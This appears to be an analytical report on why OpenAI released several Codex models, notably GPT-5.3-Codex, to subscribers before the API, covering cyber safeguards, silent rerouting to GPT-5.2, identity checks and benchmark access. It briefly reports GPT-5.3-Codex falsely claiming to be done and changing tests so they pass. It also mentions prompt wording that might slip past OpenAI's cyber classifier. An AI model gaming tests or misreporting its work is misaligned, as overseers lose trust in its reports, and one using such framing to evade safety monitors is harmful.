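|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 | Below High | None known |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 13 November 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 0 | Below High | No gap |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 15 | Below High | None |
| GPT-5.2 | About 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | About 0 | Below High | No gap |
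| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 | Below High | Enabling access "safely" |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 | High | Enabling access "safely" |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 | High | No gap |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 | High | The API needed "different safeguards" |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | High | No gap |
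| GPT-6 Astra | After 3 September 2026 | After 3 September 2026 | At most about 10 | Critical | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 0 | Unconfirmed | No gap |

The dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are for general release, after a period when only selected organisations had access. GPT-6.2 is missing because its dates are unconfirmed. A long gap is unlikely, since OpenAI's guide to the model, *GPT-6.2*, covers the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work together.

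GPT-5.3-Codex's 19-day delay was not unusual for an OpenAI coding model. The five delays were 0, 8, 15, 19 and 27 days, so it was four days longer than the median. It was also eight days shorter than the delay for its predecessor, even though GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of these models with a High rating.

### Cyber ratings and cyber abilities

OpenAI had delayed API access without a High rating before, for GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. When it launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it wrote only that API access was "coming soon". A month later, it wrote of "safely enabling access" to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was therefore already releasing models in Codex first when it began to give safety as the reason. Its reason may have changed over those weeks, or it may have found a new explanation for an existing practice.

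A High rating wasn't enough to cause a delay either. GPT-5.4 had that rating and reached the API on the day it launched. All three versions of GPT-5.6 also reached the API on their first day, though OpenAI treated them as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

The safety explanation fits the releases better if the delays depended on how much a model had improved rather than on whether it had crossed the threshold. In December, OpenAI described sharp rises on one of its main cybersecurity tests with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. These were the only three models below High that it held back from the API. It did not list a sharp rise for GPT-5.1-Codex, which had no API delay.

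OpenAI was also preparing for more dangerous models well before February. It introduced dedicated cybersecurity monitoring with GPT-5-Codex. By December, it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels", so it might have treated GPT-5.2-Codex much like a High model.

GPT-5.4 also fits this version, at least on one test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 86% of attempts on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had less reason to delay a model that was no better at this than one already in the API.

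But the coding models with the biggest jumps in cyber ability were probably also the ones that OpenAI most wanted programmers to try in Codex. A commercial motive would therefore produce much the same pattern. With so few models, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits the dates once they are known.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex did the work for GPT-5.4

The safety explanation could still hold if OpenAI needed time in February to adapt its safeguards to the API and didn't have to repeat that work for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 system card gives this some support. In it, OpenAI says it started from the cyber safeguards it had most recently developed for GPT-5.3-Codex, including those for the API. It kept the same account of who might attack and how, and the same way of sorting cyber requests by risk.

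OpenAI changed how it responded when its systems flagged something. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on signals about the user and rerouted suspicious users to a weaker model. By the time it released GPT-5.4, it had stopped rerouting people for cyber risk and could block individual messages instead. It did this, for example, for customers whose data it didn't keep and who hadn't joined Trusted Access for Cyber. The API needed this kind of change because blocking one message doesn't take the model away from everyone who shares a key.

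If OpenAI finished most of the work on these safeguards between 5 and 24 February, that would explain both the 19-day wait and why GPT-5.4 had no wait nine days later. The system card describes the safeguards as the product of a months-long effort but doesn't date the steps. The best evidence for this explanation would be a record showing that OpenAI first used message-level blocking when GPT-5.3-Codex entered the API. The explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had the blocking ready before 5 February or didn't use it until GPT-5.4.

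The reply also implies that a model should be delayed if it needs new safeguards but not if it can use the old ones. GPT-5.5 modestly supports this prediction. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model's cyber abilities as a step up from GPT-5.4's and introduces stricter classifiers, which OpenAI expected some users to find annoying. It also gives the company's clearest explanation of an API delay, stating that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that OpenAI was working on the requirements with partners and customers. The next day, OpenAI released the model in the API and added information about the API safeguards to the system card (OpenAI, 2026).

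New safeguards take more than a day to build, so OpenAI must have nearly finished them by 23 April. It could have waited until the 24th and released the model everywhere at once. OpenAI had a specific safety reason for holding back the API, but it evidently also saw some value in giving its own users the model as early as possible.

The delay for GPT-5.2-Codex is harder to explain with the reply. OpenAI wrote in April that it had first introduced cyber-specific safeguards with GPT-5.2, the general model, which had been in the API since 11 December. The coding version came out a week later but didn't reach the API for another 27 days. OpenAI said it had added further safeguards for this version and that what it learned from the release would guide how it widened access, so it may have been using Codex as a trial. The 27 days also included Christmas and New Year, which could account for a week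 or more of the delay if much of the staff was away.

### The other reasons against the same record

OpenAI didn't hold back GPT-5.4 at all, though it should have held back its best coding models the longest if it mainly wanted to beat rival coding products. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (Willison, 2026) says that the model beat GPT-5.3-Codex on every relevant benchmark, which slightly overstates the case. GPT-5.4 was a little behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by OpenAI's own figures, at 75.1% against 77.3%, and slightly ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, at 57.7% against 56.8%, so it would have been about as good an attraction for Codex.

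GPT-5.5 is an even clearer case, because OpenAI gave up exclusive use of the model after one day even though it led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 82.7% to 69.4%. It trailed Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, 58.6% to 64.3%.

The competitive explanation could still be right if it applies only to coding models. Keeping GPT-5.4 out of the API would have annoyed customers who wanted it for spreadsheets, documents and other work unrelated to Codex. Holding back a coding model mostly affects companies that make programming tools, some of which compete with Codex. All four gaps of more than a day were for coding models, which fits this version of the explanation. The exception is GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding model that had no such gap, though OpenAI replaced it as the default in Codex after only six days.

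The explanation that OpenAI wanted direct customers has the same problem, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could have attracted subscribers too. But OpenAI's treatment of people who use Codex with an API key gives this explanation some support. They had to wait for all three delayed models that OpenAI rated below High, and as with GPT-5.3-Codex, neither fit nor capacity gave OpenAI much reason to exclude them.

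GitHub's delay also looks more commercially motivated in 2025 than in 2026. GitHub (2025) began adding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Copilot on 4 December, the day the model entered the API, so Copilot users waited 15 days, as long as API users did. They waited four days for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI was using early access to disadvantage competing products, it had largely stopped doing so to GitHub by February 2026. However, GitHub may not have been ready any sooner in 2025.

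Fit with the Codex harness explains fairly well why the delay differed between coding models and general ones. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only for coding work in Codex or similar software, while it described GPT-5.1 as a general-purpose model. But GPT-5.1-Codex was also tuned for Codex, and OpenAI released it in the API alongside GPT-5.1. The exclusion of API-key users also counts against this explanation, both for the earlier models and for GPT-5.3-Codex.

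A shortage of computing power could explain some of the delays but not others. The longest gap followed the release of GPT-5.2, when the Codex team was working through the night to find enough computing power. But OpenAI added GPT-5.5 to the API after one day in late April, when analysts were describing an industry-wide chip shortage. The model's price may have helped, since higher prices reduce demand. OpenAI charged API customers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, two to three times what it charged for GPT-5.3-Codex.

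The delay may also have a practical cause, since an API release needs documentation, prices, rate limits and support for customers whose software OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI may have launched coding models in Codex as soon as they were ready and finished the API work afterwards, while planning its general models for every product from the start. This would explain most of the table without a deliberate strategy, but no public evidence confirms that OpenAI worked this way.

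### Why the record can't settle it

The long gaps ended in March 2026, when several things changed around the same time. OpenAI had just adapted its cyber safeguards to the API. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, so OpenAI had less need for exclusive models than in the autumn. GPT-5.4 also brought the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex into a general model, which made Willison wonder whether OpenAI had merged its two model lines. The API changelog lists no new model with Codex in its name between GPT-5.3-Codex and early August.

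Any of these changes could have ended the delays. Another coding-only model would help show which one did. If OpenAI gave it to API customers on the first day, that would strengthen the case that the missing safeguards caused the earlier delays. If API customers again had to wait two or three weeks, with the safeguards already in place, a commercial or practical reason would look more likely.

The comparison so far covers five coding models and about half a dozen general ones. The two groups differ in their customers and in how OpenAI trained and sold them, so a difference in their delays can't be attributed to any one cause. Outsiders also can't see how many people OpenAI assigned to each API release or how many spare chips it had at the time. A 15-day delay could have been spent on safety work or on waiting for an engineer to become free.

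The release gap also doesn't count delays that affect Codex and the API equally. GPT-5.6 has a gap of zero, but OpenAI first offered it only as a limited preview. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, says selected partners would get it through both the API and Codex. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the US government's request and didn't want this to become the normal way to release models. General access followed on 9 July in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and GitHub Copilot, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

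OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, in stages (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On 3 September it gave the model to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. 9to5Mac quoted OpenAI's promise to bring Astra to paying ChatGPT users and the API "over the coming days". The following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Subscribers also had to wait, so any gap between their access and API customers' access was shorter than the roughly ten days since the launch.

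In these two releases, OpenAI chose the first users based on who they were rather than which product they used. Its own subscribers had to wait too, so promoting Codex is an unlikely reason for the delay. In February, by contrast, OpenAI held back API access but let anyone with a paid plan use the model. This is consistent with OpenAI being less worried about cyberattacks, but also with it being glad to have its own product go first.

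Some subscribers may even have waited longer than API customers for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI released the model in the API on 29 September. According to OpenAI's release notes, Pro users got access in Codex that day, and the company was extending it to Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu.

### Older models leave Codex first

OpenAI reverses the launch order when it retires a model, so API users keep access longer than people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI's release notes announced that people signed in with ChatGPT would lose GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in Codex on 31 August. Both models would stay in the API and in Codex sessions that use an API key. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3-Codex in the same way in June. Subscribers had GPT-5.4 for about six months and GPT-5.3-Codex for about four.

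OpenAI probably chose this order because companies build software around a particular model and need time to test a new one. It gave Codex subscribers one month's notice that GPT-5.4 was leaving, compared with six months for API customers who use GPT-5.3-Codex. Subscribers still had some work to do, since OpenAI told them to update any saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on the old models. Cyber risk doesn't explain the order, because GPT-5.4 has a High rating and OpenAI took it away from the users it can identify most easily while leaving it with customers whose individual users it may not know.

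Cost may also have played a part. OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna. One day before the announcement, it had cut Terra's API price by 20% and Luna's by 80%. If the cuts reflected lower running costs, moving subscribers to these models would save OpenAI money, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use.

OpenAI seems to give people who use Codex with an API key whatever models are in the API, whether or not that helps it sell ChatGPT subscriptions. These users have to wait for a new model until API customers get it, which looks like pressure to subscribe. The retirements suggest a more innocent explanation, because the same users keep an old model along with API customers, while subscribers who lose it have to switch to an API key to get it back.

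## How developers responded to the restriction

On launch day, people who used Codex with an API key couldn't get GPT-5.3-Codex, even if they had OpenAI credit. ChatGPT subscribers, who had access, mostly argued about how good the model was. Companies that built on the API had to find another way to access it or wait. Most of the evidence comes from forum threads and posts on X, which show what people complained about but not how many shared each complaint.

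### Subscribers' first impressions

In the launch thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one subscriber compared the release to getting Grand Theft Auto IV as a child. Another, after an hour with the model, liked its strong tendency to write a failing test before building a feature, so that the test would show when the feature worked. Of those who were less impressed, one found that the model tended to work around bugs instead of fixing them, and another found that it would announce a change and then stop until told to continue. One subscriber called it about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, while others called it faster.

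*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects dozens of developers' reactions, mostly from X. The developers disagreed so much that thezvi advised serious users to try both Codex and Claude Code. Without reading any of the code, Christopher Ehrlich had GPT-5.3-Codex translate the 1989 game SimCity from C into TypeScript over four days, until it ran in a browser. Ehrlich made the agent keep working until the old and new versions gave the same results for arbitrary inputs, because the model, like others, would still falsely report that it had finished and change tests to make them pass. A user called deepfates found it good with tools but too quick to start building, and thought it missed the big picture.

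The lack of API access hardly mattered to several of these developers, who were as pleased with the subscription as with the model. Ehrlich never reached the limit of the $200 plan, and Jan Slominski compared the Plus allowance with that of Anthropic's $100 plan.

Some subscribers had trouble getting access to the model they had paid for. One Plus subscriber on the forum got an error saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account", although only ChatGPT accounts could use the model. Another had to update the command-line tool before the model appeared in its menu. On launch day, the developer deepakness noted in *OpenAI's GPT-Codex-5.3 is here* that OpenAI's models page didn't mention it.

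A user with a free account got the same misleading error after manually adding the model's name to Codex's settings file. The edit bypassed the menu but not the refusal, which supports the earlier inference that OpenAI's servers controlled who could use the model.

In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user reported trying for three days to get the model in the web version, which still defaulted to GPT-5.2-Codex. Another user blamed OpenAI's new identity checks. That was probably wrong, because OpenAI sent flagged users to GPT-5.2, the general model, not GPT-5.2-Codex. But by then people had two reasons to suspect that they weren't getting the model they had chosen, a faulty menu or a safety measure, and it was hard to tell which applied.

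### API keys and toolmakers

In the Hacker News thread on OpenAI's announcement, a user called jiggawatts said they had prepaid credit and an API key that worked in the command-line tool, but not with GPT-5.3-Codex. The new model wasn't on Microsoft Foundry either, though Anthropic's Opus 4.6 apparently already was. To jiggawatts, OpenAI looked like a company "struggling to execute on the basics". The restriction was more likely deliberate, since OpenAI had made API-key users wait for earlier Codex models too. Another commenter asked whether AI companies were "still in the walled-garden phase", with no common standard for combining one company's agent with another's software.

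Not everyone objected. The blogger thezvi found it odd that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code, but thought the decision wise given the models' different abilities and risks.

When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT sign-in in June but left it in the API, subscribers made much the same complaint in reverse. One, in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, called the move "a pricing rug pull". Another objected to the explanation that OpenAI was simplifying its range of models, because the company still ran the same models for anyone who paid by the token.

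Toolmakers' experience depended largely on their relationship with OpenAI. Cursor waited only four days. On 9 February, Altman named it and GitHub among the products getting the model that day. Cursor's users were already dividing tasks between models. One wrote in the forum thread *GPT-5.3 Codex is now available in Cursor!* that the general GPT-5.2 was better at planning and the Codex models were better at writing the code. A user who worked this way could keep planning with GPT-5.2 and needed the new model only to write the code.

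LiteLLM, whose software lets a company send requests to models from many providers in one format, had to wait for the API. *Day 0 Support*, by its engineer and two founders, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, announced that LiteLLM supported GPT-5.3-Codex on "Day 0". They must have meant the day of the API release, 24 February, because their instructions require an OpenAI API key.

The announcement also shows that adding GPT-5.3-Codex to a tool required work on how the tool handles messages. The model labels each message as either commentary, such as a remark about what it will do next, or a final answer. A tool has to save each message with its label and send both back unchanged on the next turn. Kankute and colleagues warn that losing the labels can reduce the quality of the model's work on long tasks. OpenAI handled this for Codex users because it maintained the harness, but companies with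 their own harnesses had to do it themselves, and without early access they couldn't test their work against the model until the API opened.

### ChatGPT subscriptions in other tools

Some toolmakers avoided the API by letting people use their existing ChatGPT plan. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside code editors, introduced this in January, before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. According to Cline's documentation, the user picks "OpenAI Codex" as the provider and signs in on OpenAI's website, which gives Cline a credential for the user's account. The user doesn't need an API key, and the available models depend on their OpenAI plan.

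On launch day, two people on Hacker News asked whether they could use the new model this way in the coding agent OpenCode. By mid-February they could, because a programmer called mrbeandev had modified a plugin that connects OpenCode to a ChatGPT account and posted the changes on GitHub. Another user said the modified version was working well and recommended it to anyone "eager to try out the codex 5.3". On 19 February, five days before the model's API release, someone in the same discussion reported that there was "no real need for this plugin anymore", presumably because OpenCode could now make the connection itself.

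OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had a similar connection. The code for a sign-in plugin, which OpenClaw (2026) dates to 17 February, lists GPT-5.3-Codex among the models that ChatGPT subscribers could use. The plugin uses the credential that the Codex command-line tool has stored on the user's computer, so OpenClaw's requests have much the same login details as those from Codex.

"Codex-only" was therefore never quite accurate, even before GitHub and Cursor got the model. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex by type of account, and anyone with the right account could use it in other software with a little effort. OpenAI kept these users as subscribers and could still apply its account-based safeguards, since it knew which account each request came from. But it lost control of the harness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it withheld API access mainly to keep the model in software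 it was trained for.

This route was of little use to a company with customers of its own. nummanali's *OpenCode OpenAI Codex Auth Plugin* tells people to use the plugin only for their own programming, and not for commercial services, products with several users or reselling access. nummanali set those conditions, but they follow from the plugin's design. A start-up could have asked each customer to bring a ChatGPT plan, as Cline did, but it couldn't serve all its customers from one subscription.

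It is not clear how far OpenAI approved of these connections in February. LumaDock's *How to use OpenAI Codex on OpenClaw with a ChatGPT subscription* says that OpenAI "explicitly supports" them, but LumaDock is a hosting company writing a tutorial, so this is weak evidence. Better evidence came at the end of March, when Romain Huet said that people should be able to use their subscriptions wherever they like. By 15 May OpenAI was working with the maker of the code editor Zed, which announced that ChatGPT subscribers would get the same usage in Zed as in Codex.

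Anthropic took the opposite approach. One person who asked about OpenCode on 5 February did so because Anthropic had "started to enforce their TOS" (terms of service) against OpenCode's use of Claude subscriptions. Zed (2026) wrote in its May announcement that from 15 June Anthropic would bill credits for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, separately from subscribers' usual limits. Zed was advertising a partnership with Anthropic's rival, but the pricing change it described was public.

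Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to any API customer from the first day but tried to limit its flat-rate subscriptions to its own software. OpenAI withheld GPT-5.3-Codex from the API but let subscribers use their subscriptions in other companies' tools. The difference probably has something to do with their market positions. Heavy users of other companies' agents can be expensive to serve at a flat rate, and Anthropic, which had the more popular coding agent, had less to gain than OpenAI from subsidising them.

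### GPT-5.2 in the logs

On 12 February, a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. They turned on Codex's detailed logs and found that the replies were coming from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The subscriber asked in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, whether OpenAI was silently sending other people's requests to GPT-5.2 too.

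The post linked to issue 11561 on the Codex project's GitHub page, where users report faults, and to a post on X by Alexander Embiricos of the Codex team as a possible explanation. Embiricos published his post on the afternoon of 10 February, California time, judging by the number X assigned to it. The dispute was therefore about two days old when the Pro subscriber ran into the problem.

Around the same time, a user on OpenAI's forum quoted a reply, evidently from someone at the company, saying that affected users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity. The reply also said OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex to tell users when the cyber checks had rerouted them. OpenAI's guide to the checks said the notices would appear everywhere "in the next few days". Rerouting had already begun, and most users could detect it only by reading logs.

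In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn gave a second explanation, that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users by mistake. The bug seemed to have been fixed, and most people didn't need to do anything to keep using the model. If that is right, OpenAI had asked some rerouted users for identity documents because of its own error, when they had done nothing that even an overcautious monitor was meant to catch. Another commenter said that sending a paying customer's request to a worse model without consent amounted to stealing.

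Neither remedy worked for everyone. The Pro subscriber later added to *Ask HN* that the rerouting was back, even after verification through OpenAI's website, and that the obvious difference in quality now made it quick to spot. This is one person's account, and the verification may not have taken full effect, but it contradicts the promise that verified users would get the model back.

OpenAI's guide gives no count of the people affected. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic, but that could still have been many people. Codex had more than a million weekly users in mid-February, so rerouting a hypothetical 1% of them would have affected over 10,000 people.

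The secrecy did more damage than the rerouting itself, because a programmer who didn't know that GPT-5.2 was answering might spend an afternoon rewriting prompts or looking for a fault in their own project instead of waiting, appealing or using another tool. It also made people suspicious of things that may have had nothing to do with safety. One forum user concluded that OpenAI had been testing different models on subscribers without telling them, and that with ChatGPT "your choice is not really your choice". OpenAI responded by making the switch visible through the notices and the name of the responding model in the logs, but this didn't address the objection that customers had paid for a better model.

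### Identity checks and false alarms

The identity checks annoyed people for other reasons. A user in the Codex Cloud thread said they had to give government identification and a video selfie to Persona, an outside identity-verification company, and complained that "paying $2400 a year is not enough", referring to the annual price of Pro. Subscribers may already have given OpenAI their name, card number and months of conversations, and some objected to another company holding their biometric data as well.

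Some complaints overstated the rule. One forum user claimed that nobody could start using GPT-5.3-Codex without proving their identity, but under OpenAI's policy logged-in subscribers had the model by default. The user was right that even organisations already verified for the API would face similar checks there, but mainly objected to software acting as both judge and jury.

OpenAI conceded part of the argument, writing that joining Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone" and that it wanted very few users to need it. That was one reason it planned to move to checking individual requests. Until then, users who thought OpenAI had flagged them wrongly could report it with a command in Codex.

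The false alarms continued into the spring. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users, describes reports from April on the project's GitHub page. One user had been reorganising their own program's interface, with no security work involved. Another was taking part in a machine-learning competition. A third was building a graphical interface for a video-downloading tool and had used their own browser cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to a website. The last case is the easiest to understand, since thieves steal cookies to take over accounts. OpenAI thanked the user and said that the report "will help us tune our classifier".

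Sources conflict on what happened to flagged users in April. Vaughan's guide still describes rerouting to GPT-5.2, even for people using newer models, but OpenAI had said in March that, with GPT-5.4, it no longer rerouted people for cyber risk. Vaughan may have relied on older documentation. The guide advises programmers to state a defensive purpose in their prompts, such as by asking Codex to find weaknesses "so we can fix them before release". If this works, it is awkward for OpenAI, because attackers can use the same wording.

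### Testing the model without an API

Independent testers usually run a new model through the API, where they can choose the harness and give every model the same instructions. With GPT-5.3-Codex, they couldn't do this at first unless OpenAI made special arrangements. As a result, thezvi wrote, there was no "usual array of benchmarks", and readers mostly had to rely on what OpenAI chose to show them.

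OpenAI's choice made it difficult to compare GPT-5.3-Codex with Opus 4.6, which was released within about half an hour of it. A Hacker News commenter could find only one test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, for which both companies had reported results on the same version. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%. When both models used the same harness, the scores were about 65% and 63%. Most of OpenAI's lead disappeared outside its preferred setup, although differences in settings, such as how long the models could reason, may also have contributed.

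Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combination of ten tests, put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first while it was still testing GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, The Decoder warned that the ranking might not last and expected OpenAI's model to pull ahead in coding. Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-5.3-Codex 54 points overall and Opus 53. Opus held first place for a while partly because it was easier to test.

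Testers could also work through Codex itself, as Irregular chose to do when it tested the model's hacking abilities for OpenAI. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it ran GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line tool with the highest reasoning setting and web search, and allowed up to 1,000 tool calls per attempt. Such a test measures the model and the harness together, so it is a sensible way to find out what a Codex subscriber could do with the model, but it gives less information about how the model would perform in someone else's product.

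Even a very simple test in Codex includes much of OpenAI's software. One forum user found that two minimal messages used about 10,000 tokens, most of which must have been instructions and tool descriptions. Willison, who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, had run into the same restriction in December with GPT-5.2-Codex. He had set up his own API access to some earlier models, but this time he asked the command-line tool for the drawing.

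Rerouting also meant that a tester using an ordinary ChatGPT account in February could have been measuring GPT-5.2 part of the time without realising it. The risk was greatest for security tests, which contain many of the requests OpenAI's monitor was designed to flag. Testers could have found the switch in the logs, but only if they thought to check.

Some developers tested the model on their own work instead. One team compared the new models on its Rails web application, and a member reported on Hacker News that GPT-5.3-Codex was "far and away the best", as well as much faster and cheaper. The member added that cost wasn't relevant yet, because the model was available only through a ChatGPT plan. The team could count tokens but couldn't calculate their cost without an official price. The result may not hold for other applications, but it was probably more useful to that team than any public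 ranking.

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can handle, published a result for GPT-5.3-Codex before the API opened. The news site AIgazine reported that OpenAI had given METR access through the API and that the model's 50% time horizon was roughly 6.5 hours. This means METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about that long. METR bases the estimate on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for each. The model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than the experts.

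The dates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* make that report of special access believable. METR runs each task six times, checks for cheating and often has to restart failed runs, so an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It added GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February, 15 days after the launch, so it must have started the evaluation well before the public could buy access. The table compares this with other releases.

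| Model | Launch | General API release | METR result | Days from launch to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
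| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The lack of API access doesn't seem to have slowed METR down. It published its result for GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as its result for Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy from the start, and its results for the two Codex models took less time than those for the two general models that were in the API at launch. METR's staffing and priorities probably mattered more. But METR could work this quickly only because OpenAI gave it access, so OpenAI had a say in who could check its claims during those 19 days.

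Testers without such an arrangement had to start later. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, lists the release date of GPT-5.3-Codex as 24 February, 19 days after the Codex-only launch. It ranks the model fifth of 55 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and third of 95 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. A tester who began on 24 February and took METR's usual one to two weeks would have finished between 3 and 10 March. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, so the results could easily have been out of date when they were published.
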